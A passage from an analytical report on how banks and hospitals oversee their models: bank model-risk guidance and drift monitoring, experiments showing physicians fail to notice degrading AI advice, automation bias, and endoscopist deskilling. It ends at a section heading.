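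For competence, the 2011 guidance asked for both technical skill in modelling and familiarity with the business that uses the model. A statistician who has never worked in lending may not realise that a jump in applications from one car dealer is suspicious.

The regulators wanted validators, the staff who test models, to be independent, with no part in building or using the model and no stake in the result. They suggested tying validators' pay and appraisals to the quality of their criticism. They accepted that developers and users might do some of the testing, provided an independent person reviewed it critically.

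At Michigan, the hospital's committee had the influence that the nurses lacked on their own. The 2011 guidance gave control staff in banks the authority to restrict a model's use. An organisation chart cannot show whether validators have influence, but the guidance offered a practical way to judge it by looking for cases where a bank changed a model because of their work.

The regulators also said that a bank should not rely only on a model's users to criticize it, because users are less likely to question results that benefit them and concentrate on whatever affects their own measured performance. A branch manager who earns a bonus for new loans will complain about a model that refuses good customers, but probably not about one that approves bad ones. The nurses, by contrast, had a reason to complain, because every false alert gave them extra work. Front-line staff are therefore more likely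 to report errors that hurt them than errors that help them.

### Waiting for loans to go bad

Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. In back-testing, one form of outcomes analysis, the bank takes a period that the developers did not use to build the model, waits until the forecast horizon has passed, and checks whether the results fall within the expected range.

That wait is long in lending because the FICO score ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments within 24 months. A full test of scores from January 2026 therefore has to wait until January 2028. The OCC wrote in 1997 that the quality of new borrowers normally takes up to 18 to 24 months to become apparent. In the 2011 guidance, regulators therefore recommended "early warning" measures that begin soon after a model is introduced. For instance, a bank might count borrowers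 who miss one of their first three payments. The regulators said such measures complement back-testing but don't replace it.

Banks also have to decide which aspect of performance to test. In an example from the OCC's 1997 bulletin, a score of 200 used to mean 60 good accounts for every bad one and now means 30, so the share of bad accounts at that score has risen from 1.6% to 3.2%. If the odds also halve at all other scores, people with higher scores are still safer than people with lower scores. A measure of how well the model ranks borrowers, such as the AUC, may then hardly change while the bank's losses nearly double.

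The bank can keep using such a model if it raises the minimum score for a loan. The problem is worse if the odds also become more alike across scores, because the model is then losing its ability to tell good borrowers from bad. Even then, the OCC set no point at which a bank must build a new model. It left the bank to decide, based on its tolerance for risk and on how the extra losses compare with the cost of a replacement.

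The 2011 guidance recommended that banks adjusting a model test the old and new versions against the same real outcomes. If the new version does no better, it probably needs further changes before it replaces the old one.

### The population stability index

Since repayment data arrive late, banks also watch the people applying. This is part of ongoing monitoring, which under both the 2011 and 2026 guidance means checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change. The OCC's 1997 bulletin recommends comparing the actual distribution of scores with the expected one as an early warning. The population stability index (PSI) reduces that comparison to a single number:

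PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

The sum has one term for each band of scores. Suppose half of applicants had high scores when the bank introduced the model, and only 35% do now.

| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual / expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 35% | −0.15 | −0.357 | 0.054 |
| Middle | 30% | 35% | +0.05 | +0.154 | 0.008 |
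| Low | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | +0.405 | 0.041 |

The products add up to a PSI of about 0.10. No band can lower the index, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means the population is stable and one above 0.25 means a large shift, so this bank's PSI is right around the level at which someone should investigate.

The PSI does not show the direction of a shift. If the population had moved the other way, from 35, 35 and 30% to 50, 30 and 20%, the PSI would also be 0.10, although the applicants would look safer.

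Small samples also inflate the PSI. When nothing has changed, the average PSI is roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of new applicants. A small bank that sorts 100 applicants into ten bands should expect a PSI of about 0.09 from chance alone, while a bank with 10,000 applicants should expect about 0.001, so the same threshold makes little sense for both.

### One value, three possible causes

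Even when the shift is real, a PSI of 0.10 does not show what caused it. Suppose for simplicity that the bank lends to everyone in the table, and that the usual default rate is 1% in the high band, 3% in the middle band and 8% in the low band. With the expected mix of applicants, 3.0% of all borrowers default.

The cause may be a marketing campaign that attracted weaker borrowers. The default rate within each band stays the same, but the new mix raises the overall default rate to 3.8%. The model is still accurate for each band, and the problem is data shift. The OCC's examiners described this pattern in 1997. Banks mailed offers to people within a range of scores, and the weakest in that range accepted far more often than expected. Losses far exceeded projections even though each group repaid about as predicted.

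In a recession, applicants' scores may fall in the same way, but applicants with a given score can also become more likely to default, which adds concept drift to the data shift. If the default rate in every band doubles, the overall default rate reaches 7.6%.

The third possibility is that the applicants have not changed and the data are wrong. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a manual chapter with text from March 2007, describes how this can happen. Scoring models use the share of available credit that a person has used. If a lender fails to report a customer's credit limit, the model may substitute the customer's highest past balance. A person who owes $2,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit is using 20% of it. If the model replaces that limit with a highest past balance of $2,500, it calculates 80% and lowers the score. Actual defaults stay at 3.0%, and the bank starts turning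 away or overcharging people who would have repaid.

A credit expert would look for different evidence in each case.

| Cause | Who has lower scores | Which inputs have moved | Early missed payments at a given score | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing campaign | Mostly people who answered the offer | Several, typical of the target group | As predicted | Change the offer, the price or the minimum score |
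| Recession | People from most regions and channels, over some months | Debts, income, missed payments | More than predicted | Raise the minimum score and retest the model |
| Data fault | Everyone whose data came through one source, from a particular day | Often just one | Fewer than predicted | Repair the data and score the applicants again |

Two of the reports the OCC described in 1997 help with this. Characteristic analysis breaks applicants down by individual inputs and could show that credit use had jumped while income and length of employment had not. The other report is a log of events that affect lending, such as a campaign or a change of policy. The OCC recommended keeping this log and noted that many banks did not. An expert can also compare a dozen applications with the underlying credit reports and may find a missing credit limit in an afternoon.

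These patterns don't always hold, and causes can coincide, as when a bank launches a campaign just as a recession begins. The OCC warned that random or seasonal movements are difficult to tell from real market shifts while the bank is waiting for repayment data. A high PSI is a good reason to call the expert, whose answer may have to be provisional.

### When staff overrule the model

An override is a human decision that departs from a model's output, as when a loan officer approves an applicant the model would refuse. In 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve told banks to record the reasons for overrides and track how they turn out. The regulators treated every override as a sign that the model has limitations or is not performing as intended. They wrote that a model often needs revision or redevelopment if overrides are frequent or consistently improve results.

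The results of overrides are more informative than their number. Suppose loan officers approve 200 applicants who scored just below the minimum, and the model predicts that 10% of them will default. If 20 default, the officers have added nothing. If only eight do, luck is unlikely to explain it, and the officers probably know something that isn't in the model. The bank should then find out what it is. Perhaps a local employer has started hiring again, or these applicants have savings that the model doesn't include.

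The OCC's 1997 bulletin sorts overrides by their reasons, which makes that search easier. Policy overrides follow a special rule set by management. Informational overrides use facts that the model lacks, such as large deposits at the bank. Intuitive overrides rest on "gut feeling". If informational overrides do well, developers know what to add to the model. Successful intuitive overrides are harder to learn from, since the officer may not be able to explain them.

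This method works properly only for approvals, because rejected applicants leave no repayment record unless the bank can see how they repaid another lender. A low override rate may mean that the model is good or that staff have stopped questioning it. The OCC also wanted banks to set maximum override rates, which restrains officers who lend on a hunch but also stops the rate from rising when the model gets worse.

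SR 26-2 does not mention overrides, but it keeps the more general point that users' feedback is valuable and that business managers may question unexpected results. On the same day, the OCC withdrew its 1997 bulletin, including the advice on types of override. The FDIC's manual chapter does tell examiners to expect banks to review how overrides perform. Banks remain free to track overrides, and it would be a pity if they stopped, because the records take little effort to keep and come from people who have looked at the individual case.

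### Models that a bank buys

A bank that buys a model has the same problem hospitals had with the Epic Sepsis Model, because an outside developer built it and may keep the design secret. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to validate their own use of such products. They were to ask the vendor for test results, known limitations and evidence of how it developed the model, and check whether the vendor's data was representative of their own customers. If the vendor would not reveal the code, a bank could still change the inputs slightly and see how the output changed, or compare the results with another model's.

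The guidance also called on banks to monitor a vendor's model using their own outcomes, the equivalent of local validation in hospitals. Regulators wanted banks to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible and to have a plan in case the vendor disappeared.

SR 26-2 keeps the core of this guidance. Sound practice still includes understanding a vendor model's design, development data and performance, and checking its results against outcomes. But the new text omits the list of what to demand from the vendor, the expectation that vendors will monitor their own products and report to clients, and the contingency plan. Banks can therefore no longer cite those provisions when negotiating with large suppliers.

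### Evidence that validation works

There is little published evidence on whether validation catches failing models. The regulators cite supervisory experience in their 2011 and 2026 texts, but neither counts the failing models that validators caught or missed, or compares banks with strong and weak validation. US bank examinations are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily compile such figures.

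The 1997 bulletin comes closest, and it is mostly a list of failures. Examiners found staff without enough training to monitor scoring models, and information systems too poor to track them. Some banks used models for products or regions the developers had not intended, without checking that they worked there. These findings are old, and the OCC did not report how many banks had each problem. But they do show that a bank can have a monitoring process without anyone able to use it.

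Counting the models that changed after validation, as the 2011 guidance suggested, would help only a little, because a high number could mean either good validators or bad models. A more informative measure would be how long each bank took to act on models that eventually failed, counting from the first visible sign. A bank could also give its validators models with known faults, much as an auditor can mix known errors into a sample. Without such results, the case for effective challenge rests on sound logic and long use.

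### What changed in April 2026

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Spreadsheets | "Particularly prone to model risk" | Simple arithmetic in them is outside the scope |
| Generative and agentic AI | No specific mention | Outside the scope |
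| Failure to follow the guidance | Regulators described their "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism for this alone |

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, attributes it to supervisory experience, feedback from the industry and advances in modelling. The agencies wanted the effort to match the risk. A smaller bank may still need the guidance if it relies on many complex models, but otherwise its ordinary risk management should be enough. A reasonable argument for this is that skilled validators are scarce, and a yearly review of a trivial model takes time they could spend on an important one.

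A footnote narrows the sentence about supervisory criticism. It cites existing regulations on the status of guidance and adds that regulators may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* likewise interprets the change to mean that criticism will follow when insufficient risk management is linked to such a violation or practice.

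That could still make it harder for examiners to act early. If nobody has tested a scoring model for three years, an examiner can no longer object simply because the guidance called for an annual review. The examiner has to argue that the neglect is itself unsafe, perhaps while the loans still look healthy. In 2011 the regulators warned that validation matters particularly in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic.

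According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called on regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the standard supervisors must meet before criticizing a bank, arguing that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI.

### Generative AI and agents

The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because they considered both "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models remain covered. Some of the methods fit the excluded systems poorly. Calculating a PSI requires a score, and back-testing requires an outcome to compare with a forecast, but a chatbot's answer to a customer may provide neither. Effective challenge, however, requires only a competent and independent critic with some influence,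 and it seems no less necessary for a chatbot than for a scorecard.

Critics in the trade press mostly complain that banks now have to work this out for themselves. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes this complaint, especially about agents. Another American Banker opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, points out that banks are still obliged to deal with the risks. SR 26-2 partly supports this, since it leaves the choice of controls for excluded systems to each bank's own risk management. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, is less worried and argues that examiners already have some tools for making sure these systems operate safely.

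In April the agencies also promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026.

Without waiting for the answers, examiners had begun to ask about AI during routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports a further increase in scrutiny, citing six people familiar with the matter. On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for this scrutiny, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the current US administration's term for AI in general.

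The OCC (2026) framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure rather than on technical sophistication. A simple program authorized to make payments may therefore need closer supervision than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

It also distinguishes two roles for people, which Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises. A human in the loop reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it. A human on the loop monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The choice of role can depend on how many decisions the system makes and whether the bank can reverse them. The law firm adds that the framework creates no new requirements for banks, whereas the EU AI Act legally requires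 human oversight of high-risk systems.

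## An experiment: can physicians tell that their AI is failing?

Failures that nobody notices go unreported, so outsiders rarely learn how many failing models a bank or hospital has overlooked. Researchers can instead make a system fail on purpose and ask its users what they noticed. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues did this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students who listened to recorded heartbeats with advice from an AI. The advice got worse in steps until it was wrong every time, and most participants did not report noticing.

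### Forty heart sounds

Each participant listened to 40 recordings through headphones and classified each as normal or abnormal. Abnormal meant a heart murmur or a similar sign of disease. The screen showed the patient's age group and sex, the recording's location on the chest, and two images of the sound. Participants could replay a recording as often as they liked. They also received a recommendation, "normal" or "abnormal", from what they believed was an AI system with 96% accuracy in validation.

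In fact, the researchers had edited the recommendations by hand so that each block of ten recordings contained a planned number of errors. Half the recordings in every block were abnormal.

| Block | Accuracy of the AI | Normal hearts it called abnormal | Abnormal hearts it called normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 50% | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0% | 5 | 5 |

In the last block, the images and sound also came from different recordings. The researchers intended this as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

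Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the recommendation before they heard the heart sound. The other half had to classify the sound and rate their confidence first, and could revise both after seeing the recommendation. This is an example of cognitive forcing, which means making people think a problem through before they can rely on a machine's answer. In theory, physicians then use the recommendation to update an opinion they already hold. This group's first answers also showed how well they performed unaided.

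### What the participants noticed

Accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Unaided accuracy stayed about the same throughout, so the later recordings do not seem to have been harder.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) reported a decline.

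The participants had still often disagreed with the AI. In the last block every recommendation was wrong and only two answers were possible, so every correct answer was an override, and participants overrode the AI on an average of 58% of recordings. In the first block the AI was wrong on 10% of recordings and the participants on about 19%, so they disagreed on at most 29%, even if their errors never coincided. The override rate must therefore have at least doubled, to more than half of the recordings, yet most participants did not report that the AI had got worse.

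The figures of 12.5% and 37.5% are less reliable than they look. The experiment had no comparison group whose AI stayed at 90%, so nobody knows how many people would have reported a decline that had not happened. A direct question about changes may also lead some people to say yes even if they noticed none. Others may have noticed the decline but not thought it worth writing down.

### Why judging first did not help

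Schlicker and colleagues expected the participants who judged first to catch more of the AI's errors, but in the last block they got 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Since more than 52% of their unaided answers had been correct, they must on balance have abandoned correct answers after seeing wrong advice.

With only 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the experiment doesn't establish that cognitive forcing does harm. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in the last block, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from 27 points in favour of seeing the advice first to 2 points in favour of cognitive forcing. The pattern across all four blocks did differ significantly between the groups, but not in the direction the researchers had predicted. Earlier research had found that cognitive forcing can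 reduce overreliance on AI, but in this experiment many people didn't stick to the independent opinion it had led them to form.

The ratings of confidence and trust suggest a reason. Among participants who judged first, confidence in their own unaided answers had fallen significantly by the third block, even though they were classifying heart sounds as accurately as before. Their trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth block.

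Confidence fell earlier than trust, but by a similar amount. Across both groups, confidence in the final answer fell from 3.39 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, and trust fell from 3.40 to 3.03. The difference in timing may be partly statistical. Participants rated their confidence after every recording but their trust only after every fifth, and their trust ratings varied much more from person to person, so a real fall in trust would take longer to show up. Schlicker and colleagues describe their own explanation of the timing as tentative.

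Still, the self-doubt was a reasonable response to what the participants had been told. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a physician is right about 75% of heart sounds unaided, believes that the AI is right about 96%, and assumes that the two make their mistakes independently. The two can disagree in two ways:

- the physician is wrong and the AI is right: 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.24
- the physician is right and the AI is wrong: 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.03

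So when they disagree, the physician should conclude that the mistake is their own with a probability of 0.24/0.27, or 89%. If the AI's accuracy has fallen to 60%, the two products become 0.15 and 0.30, and the physician is wrong in only a third of disagreements. The physician cannot tell from a single disagreement which calculation applies. A physician who keeps using the old accuracy figure will take the growing number of disagreements as evidence of their own decline.

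### Two tests of successful oversight

Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight may count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the person would unaided. The participants' results look quite different under these two standards, so whether they failed as overseers depends on which one is used.

| Block | AI alone | Person with AI | Better than the AI alone? | No worse than the unaided person? |
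|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81% | No | Apparently yes |
| 2 | 60% | Above 60% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 50% | Above 50% | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0% | 58% | Yes | No |

(The answer for the first block in the last column is an inference. Schlicker and colleagues report that assisted accuracy fell below unaided accuracy in the other three blocks, and do not mention a shortfall in the first.)

In every block, the pair passed one test and failed the other. When the AI worked well, the participants made the results worse by overruling correct advice. When it worked badly, they prevented some of the damage but would have done better without the AI.

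Each test is also very easy to pass in some conditions. In the last block, where the AI is always wrong, a physician could pass the first test by tossing a coin. The second test is easy when the AI is excellent, because even a careless physician will improve by mostly following it. A hospital needs the first test to decide whether to keep the physician in the process, and the second to decide whether to keep the AI.

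The choice also depends on how often the AI fails. Going by the first and last blocks, the participants lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when the AI was working and raised it by 58 when it had failed completely. These effects balance if the AI fails completely in about 13% of cases. If failures are rarer than that, the AI alone would be more accurate on average. But the average is a poor guide here, because the failures would come together and could harm every patient for a week. This is a reason to think of oversight as insurance, and to look for a cheaper way than using a physician to detect a total breakdown.

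Other kinds of diagnosis show the same split. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians worked through complex written cases. Their median score was 74% with conventional resources and 76% when they could also use GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, well below the 92% that GPT-4 scored alone. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA argued that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two together. That may well be true of average accuracy while a system is working, but it does not settle who would notice if the system stopped working.

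### How far the result applies

The sample was fairly junior. Besides the students, there were 19 resident physicians, who still worked under supervision, and only 11 experienced physicians. Few of the participants were cardiologists. Schlicker and colleagues found that experience made no difference to the results, but 11 experienced physicians are too few to rule out a moderate advantage.

The experiment also separated the task from the rest of a physician's work. A physician who hears a heart murmur would normally talk to the patient, check other signs and perhaps order an ultrasound scan, any of which could expose a wrong recommendation. But physicians in a clinic are also tired, short of time and have other things to watch, while the experiment gave people one job in a quiet room, with unlimited replays. It is therefore hard to be confident that physicians would do better on a real ward.

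The blocks always came in the same order. Participants may have become tired or discouraged as the session went on, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of the failing AI. In the last block, the AI's accuracy fell to zero just as sound and image stopped matching, so either change or both could explain the results. The decline was also much quicker than most real drift. If a system's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% over a year, its users would have a much smaller change to notice, but more time to notice it.

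Schlicker and colleagues write that each block contained "the same ten trials", which probably means that everyone heard the same ten recordings within a given block, since the researchers selected 40 recordings and ran a pilot to match the difficulty of the blocks. If the phrase instead means that the same ten recordings were used in all four blocks, participants might have remembered their earlier answers.

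The advertised accuracy of 96% probably affected the results most. It gave participants a strong reason to defer to the AI, and a lower figure might have made them more suspicious. But vendors do advertise such figures, and this one came from published results for a real system. It was also slightly wrong for these recordings from the start. Participants read that the AI detected 97% of abnormal hearts and correctly cleared 89% of normal ones. With equal numbers of each, such a system would be right 93% of the time. It could reach 96% only if nearly nine in ten hearts were abnormal. A hospital should therefore give its staff the figure from its local validation, and withdraw it when there is reason to think it no longer holds.

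### When a single suggestion is wrong

In most experiments on automation bias, researchers mix a few wrong suggestions in with good ones and count how many people accept the wrong ones. The quality of the suggestions does not decline during the experiment.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a standard category that guides follow-up care. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

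| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 80% | 20% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81% | 25% |
| 5 very experienced | 10.8 years | 82% | 46% |

Experience mattered mainly when the AI was wrong. In those cases, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the beginners to get the category right, but they still got more than half of them wrong. The figures on experience come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, which also reports that the beginners gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a two. This may help explain why they deferred to the AI.

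The danger in practice is probably smaller than these percentages suggest. Real systems for reading mammograms are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and no patient's treatment depended on the radiologists' answers. The radiologists also never read the images without AI, so the study cannot separate the harm of wrong advice from the loss of helpful advice.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compared readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in the brain's blood vessels, and the AI sometimes marked one that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the share dropped from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. With only 30 readings per experience level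 in each condition, the study can't show that experts are immune to this bias, but it does suggest that expertise protects people more in some tasks than in others.

An AI can also mislead by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. On cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The test set contained an unusually large number of errors, so the effect may differ in size in ordinary screening. But missed cancers are more worrying than false alarms, because a false alarm at least directs the reader to a spot they can check.

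### Training in AI did not prevent it

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

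The physicians offered error-free AI recommendations scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered recommendations with planted errors scored 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That is an average over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Use of the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

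The trial shows that 20 hours of training is not enough to make a physician a reliable check on a language model. This matters for organisations that meet their duty of oversight by sending staff on a course. The training in the trial may still have helped. Every participant had taken it, so untrained physicians might have done even worse, as Sánchez points out.

### Is automation to blame?

Zwaan and colleagues object that such effects come from wrong information rather than from automation. A radiologist who hears the wrong category from a respected colleague may also go along with it. On this view, the experiments only confirm that bad advice leads to bad decisions, and the technical name for the effect describes something already known.

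The objection is a good one, because showing that automation matters would require giving people the same wrong advice from a machine and from a human and comparing the results. The trials with mammograms and with ChatGPT did not do this. Sánchez describes an earlier experiment in which physicians received identical incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases, which supports Zwaan and colleagues.

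The "wrong information" explanation fits the silent AI less easily, because that AI gave the breast-screening readers no false statement to believe. A missing mark does seem to convey that the system found nothing there, but counting this as wrong information makes the explanation rather broad.

The practical problem for an overseer is the same under either explanation, but the cause matters more when choosing a remedy. If people defer to any confident adviser, a course on the weaknesses of AI will probably help less than a way to check the advice, such as a second test or an independent reading. A faulty model can also mislead every physician who uses it on the same day, whereas a colleague who gives bad advice misleads only the few people who ask.

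### A warning light

If physicians cannot tell which suggestions are wrong, software might flag them. In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested showing users how confident the system is in each output.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a version of this idea with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each physician assessed six cases with optional ChatGPT recommendations, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the physicians also received a nudge, a cue that draws people's attention to something but leaves them free to choose. The first part of the nudge showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The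 second part rated each recommendation with a red, orange or green light.

According to the trial's registry entry, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models from different companies each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average rating fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three were 100% confident, and orange in between.

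Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit is probably real but could be small. We can't tell from the trial which part of the nudge helped, because everyone in the group received both parts. The accuracy figure may make people more cautious or more trusting, depending on how they interpret it. Qazi and colleagues meant it as a warning, while the 96% in the heart-sound study seems to have reassured people.

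A more basic limit is that the light works only if the other models detect the mistake. Researchers planted these errors, and a capable model could probably spot many of them. But the other models may share a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself, since developers train them on much of the same text. The light would then be green, and a physician who had learned to rely on it might be less careful than one without the light.

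### Catching an error and noticing a trend

A physician who rejects a wrong recommendation protects one patient, but protecting later patients requires someone to notice that the recommendations have become worse in general. The trials with planted errors measure whether participants catch individual errors, while the heart-sound experiment also measured whether they noticed the overall decline. Its participants caught a fair number of errors but mostly missed the decline.

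*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposes separate measures for the two situations. For a single wrong recommendation, it compares a person's accuracy before and after seeing the advice. For a lasting decline, it tracks performance over time as a share of its earlier level, which captures both how far performance fell and how long it stayed down. In a chess experiment that Liu reanalysed, players' performance dropped sharply when the AI's advice got worse and then partly recovered. People can therefore adapt to a bad adviser, at least when its quality drops once and stays there. The heart-sound participants could not adapt in this way because their AI kept getting worse.

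People may miss a trend even when they know the right answers. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025), 80 people judged whether images contained more orange or more blue, with help from an automated assistant. Over 300 images, the assistant's accuracy either rose from 50% to 100% in ten-point steps or fell from 100% to 50%. Participants learned the correct answer after each image, which is feedback that a physician lacks, but their trust still did not follow the assistant's accuracy. Those who started with a reliable assistant trusted it more throughout, and their results got worse as it became less accurate. The participants were online workers doing a trivial task, and the researchers asked about trust, not about whether anyone had noticed a change.

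Part of the difficulty is that one person sees too few cases. The invented physician from before, who is right 75% of the time, will disagree with an AI that is 96% accurate on 27% of recordings, and with one that is 60% accurate on 45%. In a block of ten recordings, that means about three disagreements with the working AI and four or five with the failing one. The physician would see five or more disagreements in about one block in ten with the working AI and in only about half of blocks with the failing one, so a sensible person would not report a problem on this evidence.

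Now suppose 24 such physicians each assess ten different patients and the hospital counts how often they disagree with the AI. It should expect about 65 disagreements if the AI is working and 108 if it is failing. Chance would typically move the total by only about seven, so a simple count would make the decline obvious, even though no physician could be sure of it and nobody yet knew the right answers. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than physicians to detect malfunctions at scale.

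Cognitive forcing could help hospitals detect a failing AI, a use the experiment did not test. Counting how often physicians' final answers differ from the AI's misses disagreements where the physician deferred to the AI. Answers recorded before the recommendation appears would capture them. Participants who judged first often abandoned correct answers, but their recorded first answers remained just as accurate while the AI declined. A hospital could collect first judgements on a random sample of cases and compare them with the AI's output each week. Disagreement can rise for other reasons, such as a change in patients or new staff, so the hospital would have to investigate the cause. The method also requires physicians who can still judge heart sounds without help, a skill that long reliance on AI may erode.

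## Colonoscopy: do doctors lose the skill needed to check the AI?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the patient's large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Many clinics now use software that analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The endoscopist still has to decide whether each box marks a real polyp, and to find the polyps that the software misses.

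If the software misses an adenoma, it marks nothing on the screen, and the adenoma may go unnoticed for years unless the doctor spots it unaided. A doctor who can no longer find adenomas alone therefore cannot tell when the software starts to miss more of them. By Bainbridge's argument, people who rely on automation will lose this kind of skill, and colonoscopy is one of the few jobs where researchers have looked for that loss in ordinary work.

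### The adenoma detection rate

An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with a higher ADR are less likely to develop bowel cancer after the examination. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that guidelines recommend an ADR of at least 25%, and that recent data suggest a rate of 35% or more significantly reduces the risk of bowel cancer after colonoscopy. It also reports that a single colonoscopy misses about 26% of adenomas, but only 9% of advanced ones, which are closer to becoming cancer.

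The ADR depends on the patients as well as the doctor, because older people and men have more adenomas. It is also probably a better measure of a doctor working alone than of one using AI. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest that a high ADR goes with fewer later cancers because it reflects a thorough examination. If software raises the rate by pointing out tiny adenomas, the doctor hasn't necessarily been more thorough.

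### Four Polish clinics

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI detection software in late 2021 as part of a trial. In the trial, the date of a patient's colonoscopy determined whether the software was used.

The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The same 19 endoscopists worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

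Before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were alike, about six in every hundred patients had adenomas that the doctors missed but would have found a few months earlier.

Budzyń and colleagues also adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, and for differences between doctors. With these adjustments, the odds of finding an adenoma after exposure to AI were 0.69 times the odds before (95% confidence interval for this odds ratio, 0.53 to 0.89). The odds are the probability of finding an adenoma divided by the probability of not finding one.

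The five women among the endoscopists did about a quarter of the colonoscopies but account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall. Their rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on five doctors, who are too few to support conclusions about women in general.

### Did the AI cause the fall?

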